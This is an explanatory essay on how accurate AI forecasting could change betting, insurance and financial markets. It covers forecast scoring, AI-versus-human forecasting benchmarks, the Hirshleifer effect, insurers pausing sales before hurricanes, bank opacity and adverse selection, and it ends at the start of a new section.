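# What happens to competitive markets when AI makes outcomes predictable

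## What does a predictable outcome mean, and how well does AI forecast now?

Betting, insurance, professional sport, elections and much of finance depend on uncertainty about what will happen. Bookmakers take bets because people disagree about results, insurers sell cover because nobody knows whose house will burn, and people watch a match partly to find out who wins. AI systems can now research a question and estimate the probability of each possible answer about as accurately as the best human forecasters. Economists have studied for decades how better information that arrives early can improve trade in a market or stop it.

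Suppose people have bet on a football cup final, and a few million plan to watch it. A furniture shop has promised to refund its customers if the local team wins, and wants insurance to cover the refunds. An AI forecaster then gives the local team a 95% chance of winning, and events it gives a 95% chance do happen 95% of the time. The bets, the policy and the broadcast all change in value, but much depends on who sees the forecast and when. If the insurer sees it before selling the policy, the premium will be close to the full cost of the refunds. If only one bettor sees it, that bettor can profit from everyone still betting at the old odds. If the whole country sees it, nobody will still be offering the old odds, and some viewers may decide not to watch.

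Outcome uncertainty is how much doubt remains about a result, given what people know. For a result with two possible answers, it is greatest when each has a 50% chance. It can differ from person to person. A final can be wide open to a fan who reads the sports pages and much less open to somebody who has read the goalkeeper's medical report. Outcome uncertainty can be low because a contest is uneven or because somebody has forecast it well. When a champion side meets a team of amateurs, it is low for everybody, and this takes no forecasting skill. If the teams look equal, it can fall only if somebody finds information that others have missed.

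A public forecast is one that everyone in the market sees at the same time. Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, published examples in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). It lists probabilities from three AI forecasting firms (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch) alongside those of experts and an online forecasting community, and anyone can read the reasoning. A private forecast is one that only some participants have, such as the estimate inside a trading firm's software.

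In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, and the prices turn their private forecasts into something like a public one. If a contract that pays $1 when the local team wins trades at 62 cents, the price implies roughly a 62% chance of a win. The estimate is rough because fees, tied-up money and people who bet for fun all shift prices a little.

### Scoring a forecast

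A single probability forecast is hard to judge. If a forecaster gives a team an 80% chance of winning and the team loses, the forecast could still have been right, because a team with an 80% chance loses one time in five. Judging a forecaster takes many forecasts, and the first thing to check is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

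Calibration is necessary for a good forecast, but it is easy to achieve. Suppose the home side wins 500 of 1,000 matches. A forecaster who gives the home side a 50% chance every time is perfectly calibrated but not useful, because the forecast is the same for every match. A better forecaster sorts the matches into 500 where the home side has an 80% chance and 500 where it has a 20% chance, and the home side wins 400 of the first group and 100 of the second. An even better one sorts them into 95% and 5% and is still calibrated.

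The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the difference. It is the average, over all events, of the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so a lower score is better. The forecaster who always gives 50% misses by 0.5 every time and scores 0.25. The one who gives 80% or 20% misses by 0.2 four times in five and by 0.8 the fifth time, and scores 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. For the one who gives 95% or 5%, the score is 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025 = 0.0475.

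A calibrated forecaster who gives a yes-or-no event probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). This expression is also a convenient measure of how uncertain the outcome is, because it peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when the outcome is certain.

Overconfidence worsens a forecaster's score. Someone who gives 95% to events that happen only 80% of the time scores 0.1825 on average, worse than the 0.16 they would get by giving 80%. An event's true chance, q, is the best probability anyone could reach from the information available at the time. A forecaster who gives p has an expected score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². With enough skill, a forecaster can reduce the second term, their own error, to zero, but the first term remains.

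Squared probabilities are not easy to read, so Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed the Brier Index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The index is one minus the square root of the Brier score, written as a percentage. Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100.

| Calibrated forecaster who gives | Brier score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0.25 | 50 |
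| 80% or 20% | 0.16 | 60 |
| about 89% or 11% | 0.097 | 69 |
| 95% or 5% | 0.0475 | 78 |
| 100% or 0%, always right | 0 | 100 |

The row at 69 marks the score of the best human forecasters on ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters by the Forecasting Research Institute. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the current figure as 68.9 and explains it with a forecaster who gives 68.9% to a list of events that all then happen. The arithmetic is right, but that forecaster is badly calibrated and should have given 100%. A calibrated forecaster reaches the same score by giving each event a probability of about 89% or 11%, which sounds more impressive. Neither example shows how well the best forecasters would predict a cup final, because the test includes many questions that were never in much doubt (Harford's example is whether Scotland will declare independence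 by the end of the month), and these raise everyone's average.

### A predictable result and an unpredictable price

People who can forecast results cannot necessarily forecast prices. The economist Paul Samuelson showed why in his 1965 paper *Proof That Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*.

If every trader forecasts a 90% chance that the local team wins, the contract that pays $1 for a win will trade at 90 cents, since anyone who offered it at 80 would find buyers at once. In nine cases out of ten it ends at $1, a gain of 10 cents, and in the tenth it ends at $0, a loss of 90 cents. The average change in price is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0.

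The same holds for every price change before the contract pays out. If traders could tell that tomorrow's news would lift the price to 93 cents, they would pay 93 cents today. If each day's price is the expected final payout given that day's information, then today's best guess of tomorrow's price is today's price, so the expected change is zero.

Samuelson had commodity futures in mind. The price of wheat for immediate delivery can follow a seasonal pattern that every farmer knows, but today's price for delivery next March has no pattern to exploit, because traders have already allowed for the season. The proof assumes that the futures price equals the expected price at delivery, with no extra reward for bearing risk (Samuelson also treated a version with a steady return), and that traders act on what they know. Traders can make money because real markets meet these conditions only approximately.

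So a forecaster profits by being more accurate than the market price, even if the outcome remains uncertain. A 95% forecast earns nothing when the price is already 95 cents. A 52% forecast earns money on average when the price is 50 cents, although the result is still almost as uncertain as before. Suppose a bot bets $1 at that price on each of 10,000 unrelated events. Before fees, it expects to gain about $400, with a standard deviation of about $100, so it will almost certainly finish ahead even though it predicts each event barely better than a coin flip.

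A contract's current price also determines how much movement to expect before the result. If you square each price change between now and the result and add up the squares, the expected total is p(1 − p), the same expression as before. That total is 0.25 for a contract at 50 cents and 0.0475 for one at 95 cents, about a fifth as much.

### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

In July 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, described asking FutureSearch's AI forecaster for the chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It started several sub-agents, consulted 212 sources, and returned 7% after five minutes and $8 in credits. Preseen's forecaster gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster (psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for the people who do best in forecasting tournaments) gave 5–10%, depending on how one reads the question.

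Three answers to one question about 2040 prove little. Larger comparisons come from ForecastBench and from Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for people and bots.

Harford reports ForecastBench scores of 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 68.9 for superforecasters, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little above 61 for language models without special tuning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a post from July 2026, describes two kinds of question. Software generates the first kind from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. AI has an obvious advantage on these, since they mostly require looking up how often similar things have happened before, and 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard. The second kind comes from prediction platforms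 and more often concerns one-off events. On these, a system from the firm Cassi AI became the first model to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast, which is the middle of the group's answers to each question.

The human side of the comparison is its weak point. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust for the fact that people and machines answered different questions, and it warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Kučinskas and colleagues put the superforecasters at 70.6 when they introduced the index, and Harford later found them at 68.9, although both scores rest on forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the parity claim on this ground, and adds that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and updated little. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but the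 objection is fair. The median of old estimates from people working alone is probably easier to match than the forecasts of a team that revises them every morning.

Metaculus has people and bots answering the same questions in the same season, which removes that problem. It runs an open tournament, the Metaculus Cup, on roughly fifty questions at a time. In the spring 2026 Cup people took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third. In July, according to Astral Codex Ten, forecasters on the site gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer edition. By 20 August, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, was reporting a bot in first place and five bots in the top ten, and when the tournament closed in September AI systems held the first two places, as AFP reported that October. No AI had won before. (One 15% event coming true is no mark against the people who gave it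 15%.)

In a tournament of fifty questions, luck can greatly affect the rankings. Preseen's bot ranked third in spring but had dropped to fortieth by July. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

In December, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a more careful comparison of a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. Metaculus scores are based on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so on a yes-or-no question this lead means about a quarter of one per cent more probability on the right answer, which is negligible. With a gap that small, Wilson's p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about three points, so the data would also fit a real lead of five points for either side.

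The change over time is more informative than the latest gap. The bots trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, and 1.25 in spring 2026.

Average scores hide how much the bots vary in skill. The four best individual scores in Wilson's comparison all belonged to professionals, who took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so the claim that AI forecasts as well as experts holds for the best systems but not for bots in general. General-purpose models are catching up with specialised ones. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they are about six months behind.

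In August 2026 de Neufville abandoned the view, written a year earlier, that language models could not compete with good human forecasters. One explanation for how fast the gap closed is that forecasting depends less on intuition than it seemed to. People use judgment where proper research would take too long, but a bot can do in half an hour what takes de Neufville a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. The bots' remaining flaws are fairly mundane: they cannot use some web pages, are sometimes overconfident, and sometimes miss connections that another forecaster would make.

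The parity has not been shown to hold on some types of question. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts (if this party wins, how likely is a crash?) than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Both people and AI systems have also forecast AI progress poorly. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, within the year. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the list, was proved using AI.

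Samuelson's test is whether a forecast makes money. *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) compared the quarterly earnings forecasts of a start-up called Samaya with Wall Street's estimates, and Samaya won 40 times out of 50. That is less remarkable than the one-in-80,000 odds of doing so well by coin toss suggest, because large American companies report earnings above the analysts' consensus roughly three times in four, so a forecaster who only nudged every estimate upward would win well over half the time. Forty out of 50 is still good, but it might not make money, since share prices may already allow for the analysts' habit of guessing low.

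AI has had less of an advantage in deep markets that many professionals watch. Harford notes that AI systems are no better or worse than the market at forecasting interest rate decisions.

Returns have been higher in thinner markets. At a conference on prediction markets, one founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Another said that a portfolio designed not to depend on the general direction of share prices was beating the stock market by 25%. The Kalshi figure is a 57,000-fold gain, or about 5% a day, compounded. Such a gain doesn't require perfect foresight. Astral Codex Ten explains that plenty of people can beat a prediction market, but they spend hours finding a mispriced contract and can then invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. A bot can do the same on hundreds of markets a week.

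The same arithmetic limits the gain. Alexander asked the founder whether the AI could do as well over another seven months, which would make $200 billion at the 100,000-fold rate the firm quotes. The founder said no, because Kalshi has only so much easy money, the AI had already taken it, and others with similar systems were now competing for the rest.

### How much doubt can any forecaster remove?

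*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argued that AI would not surpass people at forecasting the way it did at chess. Human limits at chess are severe, and machines went far past them. Forecasting, they said, has a high "irreducible error" because events are partly random, and trained people are already close to that minimum error. They predicted, in a passage Astral Codex Ten reprints, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams with simple automated tools.

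The argument makes two claims, and the second could be false even if the first is true. The first is that a floor exists, which nobody seriously disputes. It is the term q(1 − q) in the formula above. The second is that good human forecasters are already near that floor, which has to be measured.

So far the measurements fit Kapoor and Narayanan's view reasonably well, since it predicts a steep climb that flattens at the human level. The bots gained almost 19 points on the professionals between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, then one point in the following season. But each season's result is uncertain by three or four points, so a real gain of five would look much the same. Two seasons near parity would also be consistent with the bots being about to overtake the professionals. Alexander, who generally disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan, found no decisive refutation in July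 and expected another year or two of results to settle the question. The Cup result in September leans the other way from Wilson's, though first and second place over fifty questions is weaker evidence than a team comparison.

The test is also hard to interpret because the prediction concerns people with simple tools, and top human forecasters now use AI for research. If professionals match the bots partly by consulting them, a tie is weaker evidence about the limit of human forecasting than it appears.

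The earnings and Kalshi results do not directly contradict Kapoor and Narayanan, because they concern company accounts and thinly traded contracts. They do show that the floor on forecasting error can be well below the error of an existing professional consensus or market price. AI probably improves forecasts most where part of the answer is already in documents that nobody had time to read, as with the Ethiopian election results. It should improve them least where the deciding events have not happened yet.

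Most of the uncertainty about a cup final is the kind that skill can't remove. Suppose the local team's true chance of winning is 60%, and the best human forecaster gives it 50%. That forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. A perfect forecaster that takes every scouting report and injury into account gives 60% and has an expected score of 0.24, the lowest that skill can achieve. It is better than any person, but the match is still almost as uncertain as before. A near-certain forecast would require information about the day itself, such as a virus in the dressing room or a player who has agreed to lose. Some of that information appears as the event approaches, which lowers the minimum possible error, so an election is much easier to call on the eve of the vote than a year before.

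A trader with a private forecast therefore only needs it to be more accurate than human forecasts, not nearly certain. An advantage of two percentage points is enough if there are enough contracts to trade. For the furniture shop and its insurer, the gain or loss from a forecast depends on how much it changes the probability and whether it arrives before or after they sign their contract.

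## Why can a forecast that everyone sees destroy insurance?

If a furniture shop buys insurance after everyone has seen a forecast giving a 95% chance that it will owe refunds, it will pay nearly the full cost of those refunds, even if the insurer knows nothing that the shop doesn't. When a public forecast arrives before people have traded, they can no longer share the risk that the forecast has settled. Economists call this loss of insurance the Hirshleifer effect.

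Suppose one of two neighbouring farmers will earn 150 this year and the other 50, and each is equally likely to earn the 150. Both have logarithmic utility, a standard model of people who dislike risk. Their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so halving their income hurts as much as doubling it helps. They value a fifty-fifty gamble between two incomes the same as a certain income equal to the square root of the two incomes' product. On their own, each farmer therefore has a gamble worth √(150 × 50) = 86.6. If they agree in advance to pool their earnings, each gets 100 for certain.

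Suppose that a perfect forecast of who will do well comes out before the farmers have agreed. The farmer who is going to earn 150 has no reason to give up 50 of it, so they make no deal. Before the announcement, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 150 or 50, which is worth 86.6, even though their total earnings are still 200.

A less accurate forecast leaves the farmers some risk to insure. If it is right 70% of the time, the favoured farmer can expect 0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 50 = 120, and the other can expect 80. The favoured farmer can promise to pay 30 if the forecast is right, in return for 70 if it is wrong. The swap is fair, since 0.7 × 30 and 0.3 × 70 are both 21. It leaves the two with 120 and 80 whatever happens. But they can't insure against which of them the forecast favours. Before it comes out, each has an even chance of 120 or 80, which is worth √(120 × 80) = 98.0.

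| Forecast is right | Favoured farmer gets | Other farmer gets | Sure income worth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time (no information) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 52% | 102 | 98 | 99.98 |
| 70% | 120 | 80 | 98.0 |
| 90% | 140 | 60 | 91.7 |
| 100% | 150 | 50 | 86.6 |

For a forecast with accuracy q, the last column is 100 × √(0.75 + q(1 − q)). The term q(1 − q) measures the remaining uncertainty about the outcome, as it does in the Brier score. The damage is tiny at first but grows quickly as accuracy rises. A 52% forecast, which was accurate enough to make money for a bot betting on thousands of contracts, leaves each farmer 0.02 worse off. Raising accuracy from 70% to 90% leaves each farmer more than 6 worse off.

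### What foreknowledge is worth to one person and to everyone

Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, credits the economist Jacques Drèze with being the first to see that information could have a negative value. The effect is named after Jack Hirshleifer, who included it in a model of a whole market in 1971. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer compared the value of knowing the future to one person with its value to everyone together.

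In the model's market, everyone has 100 units of corn now. Next year everyone will have 200 units if the harvest is good, which has a 60% chance, or 80 if it is bad. Utility is the logarithm of this year's corn plus the expected logarithm of next year's. People can trade claims on next year's corn. A claim on one unit if the harvest is good costs 0.3 units of corn today, and a claim on one unit if the harvest is bad costs 0.5. The second claim costs more, even though a bad harvest is less likely, because corn would be scarcer. Since everyone is identical, nobody wants to trade at these prices, and expected utility is 9.5370.

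Suppose only one person learns that the harvest will be good. Their claim to 80 units of corn if the harvest is bad is now worthless, but nobody else knows this, so they can sell it for 40 and buy a claim to another 133.3 units if the harvest is good. If they learn instead that the harvest will be bad, they can sell their claim to good-harvest corn for 60 and end up with 200 units in the bad harvest rather than 80. Averaged over good and bad news, their expected utility is 10.2100.

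They can do better still by speculating. When they learn that the harvest will be good, they spend their whole wealth, worth 200 units of today's corn, on good-harvest claims and get 666.7 of them. Then they tell everyone, which raises the price of a claim from 0.3 to 0.5 and their wealth to 333.3. They use the gain to eat more both now and next year, and their expected utility is now 10.8830.

If everyone gets the news at the same time, prices jump in the same way, but each person still owns the same corn as before, so expected utility remains 9.5370.

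| Who knows the harvest in advance | Expected utility | Same as having this much more corn, now and next year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9.5370 | 0% |
| One person, who trades only for their own use | 10.2100 | 40% |
| One person, who also speculates | 10.8830 | 96% |
| Everyone | 9.5370 | 0% |

The last column converts Hirshleifer's utilities, which are hard to interpret directly. The private forecaster's gain comes entirely from the people who traded with them at the old prices, so any labour or money spent on getting the forecast is wasted from the community's point of view. Hirshleifer compares this spending to mining gold to increase the quantity of money. With logarithmic utility, the first gain, 0.673, is exactly the entropy of a 60/40 event, another measure of uncertainty, so a private forecast is worth most when the outcome is most uncertain.

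In this version of the model, a public forecast is useless but harmless, because people who all own the same thing have no insurance to lose. It does harm when people own different things, as the two farmers do. If some fields do well in wet years and others in dry ones, a forecast announced before trading opens makes one group richer and the other poorer, and nobody can tell beforehand which group they will be in. Hirshleifer's traders dislike that gamble, so they would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. If the outsider's forecast were perfect, each of the two farmers would pay as much as 13.4 of their guaranteed 100.

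According to Hatchondo's summary of a later paper by Edward Schlee, better public information that arrives before trade typically makes everyone worse off in any of three situations: when total income is fixed, as with the two farmers; when some traders don't mind risk, as is roughly true of a large insurer; or when the economy behaves as if it contained a single typical person.

### Signing before the news

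Hirshleifer thought it more realistic to assume that people trade both before and after the news. The forecast then does no damage, because the contracts people have already signed still hold. The two farmers who pooled in January still get 100 each, whatever a forecaster announces in February.

The same goes for the furniture shop. Suppose its refunds would cost $1 million, the final is an even match, and a forecast due next week will give the local team either a 95% or a 5% chance of winning. A fair premium is $500,000 today and will be either $950,000 or $50,000 next week. Waiting doesn't change the average premium, but it exposes the shop to a gamble almost as large as the refunds. The shop can avoid the gamble by buying insurance today.

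This remedy works only if people know they need cover before the forecaster can predict whether they will claim, and it protects them only while the contract runs. A homeowner with a one-year policy is insured against a fire this year. If a forecast then shows that the house will probably burn within five years, the next premium will reflect that risk. The further ahead AI can predict, the longer a contract must be to give the same protection.

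Whether an announcement is scheduled matters for the same reason. The Federal Reserve normally announces interest rate decisions on dates it has published in advance, but in January and April 2001 it cut rates between meetings. Hatchondo describes a study by Banerjee and Seccia, who found unusually heavy trading in interest rate futures on the day before scheduled meetings, but not before the two surprise cuts. If some of that trading was hedging, people who would have hedged before a scheduled meeting had no chance to do so before the surprise cuts. The study doesn't establish how much of it was hedging.

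Foreknowledge can also help everyone if it changes what people produce. Hirshleifer adds an investment to the corn market: each person can give up one unit of corn now to get 2½ extra units next year, but must choose whether to get them in a good harvest or a bad one. At the original prices, the extra corn is worth 0.75 units of corn now if it comes in a good harvest and 1.25 if it comes in a bad one. An earlier draft, *Notes on the Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer 1967), gives the break-even yields as 3.3 units for a good harvest and 2 for a bad one. Without foreknowledge, everyone therefore invests for a bad harvest, and if the harvest is good, they lose all the extra corn.

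If everyone learns that the harvest will be good, the price of good-harvest corn rises to 0.5, investing for a good harvest becomes more profitable than investing for a bad one, and people end up with 202.5 units instead of 200. If only one person learns it, nothing improves. That person still invests for a bad harvest, because 2½ units of bad-harvest corn still sell for 1.25 to people who don't know the corn is worthless.

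In Hirshleifer's example, public news raises expected utility by about 0.0075, while private news raises one person's by about 0.67, some 90 times as much. People therefore have far more reason to discover information than to publish it, unless they have already placed a bet that will pay off once the information is public. The 1967 draft suggests subsidizing industrial espionage as a way to spread information.

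The farmers, too, might be able to prepare for a shock if they learn of it early, for instance by saving more or planting something hardier. Gaballo and Ordoñez (2021), in *The Two Faces of Information*, call this self-insurance. Public information makes self-insurance easier and market insurance harder, and their model gives the conditions under which market insurance is better. Under those conditions, a public forecast does harm even if it is free and precise. But withholding the forecast isn't enough to get the best result, because individuals buy too little insurance when they ignore how their trades benefit everybody else.

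In the two-farmer example, a perfect warning would have to raise the unlucky farmer's income from 50 to about 67 to make up for the lost pool, since √(150 × 66.7) ≈ 100. If the farmers pooled first and then got the warning, each would end up with about 108, assuming the unlucky farmer still prepares when half of the benefit will go to the neighbour.

### Storm warnings and flood insurance

Insurers in hurricane-prone areas stop selling when a storm approaches. Florida's largest property insurer is Citizens Property Insurance Corporation, which the state created. Once the National Weather Service issues a tropical storm or hurricane watch or warning for any part of Florida, Citizens agents cannot sell new coverage or increase existing coverage anywhere in the state, whatever start date the customer requests. Citizens imposed this rule at 5:05 p.m. on 23 September 2024 for the system that became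 Hurricane Helene (Citizens, 2024).

Six weeks later, Citizens again suspended binding on policies because of the forecast for Hurricane Rafael, which was coming up from the Caribbean (Insurance Journal, *Florida's Citizens Suspends Binding on Policies as Another Storm Churns*, 2024). It resumed three days later, on 7 November, after Rafael turned towards Mexico and the forecast changed (Insurance Journal, *Citizens Resumes Binding as Rafael Turns Away From Florida*, 2024).

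North Carolina's coastal insurance pools use a cruder trigger. Under the NCJUA-NCIUA's *Associations' Named Storm Restriction Rule*, they stop accepting new business the day after a named storm's centre enters the area between 60° and 90° west and 11.5° and 37° north. That area covers most of the Caribbean, so a storm can stop sales in North Carolina before anyone can tell whether it will reach the state. The pools applied the rule to Erin in August 2025.

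Two farmers with a 70% forecast still found a swap that suited both, but insurers facing a storm stop selling instead of raising their prices. An insurer that sets its premiums for a whole year can't easily change them in an afternoon, and Miami Herald's *About to buy a home in Florida* reported the industry's explanation that there is no time to check each property. A hurricane also damages thousands of insured houses at once, so the claims don't average out. A statute on the Florida Senate's website exempts a hurricane pause from its requirements if the insurer resumes sales within 72 hours after hurricane conditions have left the state.

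People who need to buy cover during those few days lose out. When Hurricane Ian approached in 2022, the Miami Herald reported an estimate that the pause would affect about 10% of home buyers across the state, because mortgage lenders require insurance. Cash buyers, nearly half of purchasers in South Florida, could still buy. Most other homeowners already had policies, which insurers could not cancel in response to a forecast. The same forecast also let people board up their windows and leave, so suppressing it to protect a few days of insurance sales would be a mistake.

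Federal flood insurance addresses the problem with a waiting period. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, a new policy takes effect 30 days after the buyer has completed the application and paid. *Lender Force-Placed Flood Insurance*, in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook, attributes the wait to adverse selection, meaning that some owners would otherwise buy only once they thought a flood was likely. This problem differs slightly from the farmers', but a public forecast is enough to cause it. If the premium stays the same while the river rises, everyone downstream can see that the insurance is a bargain without knowing more than the insurer.

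The law exempts people who buy the policy in connection with a new or renewed loan, owners whose flood maps have just changed, and some owners threatened by floods after wildfires on federal land. In United Policyholders' *Property owners in the path of Mississippi*, a reposted news report, a Louisiana bank chief describes owners who feared that the levees would fail and used the loan exemption, taking out mortgages on their homes to get flood cover at once.

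A waiting period works only if it is longer than the time over which forecasts are useful. Thirty days is ample for a flood that follows a tropical storm, but it leaves less margin for a river that rises over weeks. If AI forecasters could predict floods two months ahead, a 30-day wait would do very little to stop people from buying insurance only once a flood is forecast.

### Why banks keep secrets

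Some economists think that a large part of the financial system works because people don't look too closely at what lies behind it. *Banks as Secret Keepers* (Dang, Gorton and colleagues, 2017) sets out the argument in a model with three dates. A firm needs money at the start for a project that pays off or fails at the end. One saver has money at the start but needs some of it back at the middle date, which is when a second saver arrives.

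This example uses made-up numbers that fit the model's assumptions. Each saver has 10. The project costs 6 and pays 10 with 80% probability and nothing otherwise. For simplicity, the savers receive the whole payoff. The early saver will need 7 at the middle date, and the late saver 7 at the end.

- With a stock market, the early saver buys the whole project for 6 and has 4 left. At the middle date, expert investors work out whether the project will succeed, and the price of the shares goes to 10 or to 0. If it goes to 0, the early saver has only 4 and can't cover the 7.
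- With a bank, both savers make deposits and nobody learns how the project is going. The bank invests 6, holds 4, and takes in 10 from the late saver. It pays the early saver 7 and still has 7 for the late saver, even if the project fails. If it succeeds, they share the 10, with 3.75 for the late saver being enough to make the deposit worthwhile.

The bank can insure the early saver only because the late saver doesn't know the project's outcome. A late saver who knew the project had failed wouldn't put in 10 to get back 7. Dang and colleagues trace this idea to Hirshleifer.

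If an expert could profit from investigating a bank's loans, the bank can keep their quality secret only by lending less or issuing less money-like debt until the investigation is no longer worthwhile. Banks therefore suit firms whose projects are fairly safe and hard to evaluate, while risky or transparent firms do better in capital markets. If AI could assess a loan book for a few dollars, more loans would be worth investigating, and on this theory some lending would move from banks to markets. Nobody has yet measured such a shift.

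US banking history offers some support for the general picture. Before the Civil War, private money consisted mainly of notes issued by individual banks. In *The Development of Opacity in US Banking*, Gorton argues that the markets that had revealed information about banks' debts closed as demand deposits replaced these notes, and that bank money worked better as a result.

The same reasoning applies to short-term lending against collateral. Holmstrom (2015), in *Understanding the Role of Debt in the Financial System*, contrasts stock markets, which exist to discover prices, with money markets, which use generous collateral so that nobody has to. If a borrower pledges bonds worth about 100 for a loan of 80, the lender doesn't care whether they are worth 97 or 103. Bad public news that lowers their value to about 82 does damage partly by making it worthwhile to find out privately exactly what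 they are worth, and anyone who hasn't done so then risks trading with somebody who has. Dang, Gorton and Holmström (2020), in *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises*, argue that people then trade less to keep others from investigating.

If this is right, lenders under stress should rely more on asking for extra collateral or lending less than on raising interest rates. Dang, Gorton and Holmström (2020), in *The Information View of Financial Crises*, review the evidence on this prediction and on deliberate opacity in money markets. They are advocates of the theory and have spent years developing it.

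Regulators face this problem when they decide whether to publish the results of stress tests, which estimate whether each bank could survive a bad recession. Publishing the results could stop banks from sharing risk with each other, but if people fear that many banks are weak, withholding them can also stop trade. In the 2015 working paper *Stress tests and information disclosure*, Goldstein and Leitner conclude that a regulator should reveal nothing in normal times and some of what it knows in bad times.

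An invented example shows how partial disclosure can help. Suppose investors will deal with a bank only if they expect it to be worth at least 100, and that strong banks are worth 130 and weak ones 80. With five of each, the average is 105, so investors will deal with all ten if the regulator discloses nothing. With three strong banks and seven weak ones, the average is 95, and investors will deal with none. If the regulator publishes every bank's result, only the three strong banks survive. But if it announces only that seven particular banks have passed, and includes four weak banks with the three strong ones, the average of the seven is just over 101 and all seven survive. This works only if the strong banks can't prove their strength on their own. *Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018), the published version of this argument, finds that full disclosure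 is best in some cases and that the best rule is quite complicated in others.

### When a public forecast helps people insure

This assumes that people knew equally little before the forecast. If they disagreed, a public forecast can bring their beliefs closer together. In Hatchondo's model, rich people would normally buy shares from poor people because they can bear more risk. But people who have had a bad year guess that many others have too and are selling their shares. If the share price holds up anyway, the shares look underpriced, so the poor keep a risk that they ought to sell. Better information reduces this disagreement, and the gain can be larger or smaller than the loss from the Hirshleifer effect, depending on the model's parameters.

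A forecast can also reduce the demand for insurance without changing the expected loss. Gandhi, Samek and Serrano-Padial (2020), in *On Information and the Demand for Insurance*, found in two large surveys and a laboratory experiment that people pay more for cover when they are unsure of the odds than when they know them. Customers might therefore buy less insurance after an AI forecast confirms that their risk is exactly the 5% they had guessed.

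Publishing a forecast also helps if some people already have good private ones. *On Positive Value of Information in Risk Sharing* (Denderski and Stoltenberg, 2015) models countries that insure each other against bad years and can walk away from the deal. Each country has a reason to understate how much risk it is willing to share, and a good public forecast of its income makes this harder. When private forecasts are accurate enough, this benefit is larger than the Hirshleifer effect. In the paper's simulations, better public data on developing countries benefited households there as much as a permanent rise in consumption of up to 0.83%, and households in industrial countries as much as a rise of up to 0.26%.

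## What happens when only one side has the better forecast?

If the furniture shop and its insurer have both read the same forecast, the insurer can set the premium to match. The insurer has more reason to worry that the shop has privately asked an AI forecaster about the final and wants cover only because the answer was 95%. If the insurer can't tell which customers have done this, it must charge all of them more, and those who haven't may decide the cover isn't worth the price. This is adverse selection. The better-informed side trades only when it gains, so the other side raises its price or leaves. The 30-day wait for flood insurance addresses the same problem.

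George Akerlof described the mechanism in 1970 using second-hand cars. Sellers know whether their car is bad (a "lemon") and buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse and buyers offer even less.

Suppose five insurance customers each stand to lose $1,000, with chances of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and each will pay up to 25% more than their expected loss. If nobody knows who has which chance, the insurer breaks even at a price of $300, every customer would pay up to $375, and all five buy. Then each customer privately learns their own chance. The customers at 10% and 20% will now pay at most $125 and $250, so they leave. The other three cost the insurer $400 each on average, and at that price the customer at 30% leaves too. The last two cost $450 each on average, which both will pay, but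 the other three have lost cover they would have bought at a price equal to their own expected loss.

Insurers can also vary how much cover they sell, as Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976. Suppose customers have the same logarithmic utility as the two farmers, and each has 100 and may lose 75. Some have a 50% chance of the loss and others a 20% chance. In the model, the high-risk customers buy full cover at a fair price and end up with 62.5 whatever happens. The low-risk customers also pay a fair price, but insurers will cover only 26% of their loss, because more cover would tempt the high-risk customers to switch to the cheaper policy. Only the low-risk customers are worse off than they would be if insurers could tell the two groups apart. If high-risk customers are rarer than about one in five, the model has no stable outcome. Low-risk customers would then prefer a policy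 sold to everyone at the same price, but a rival insurer could always lure them away by offering slightly less cover at a lower price.

### What a market maker has to charge

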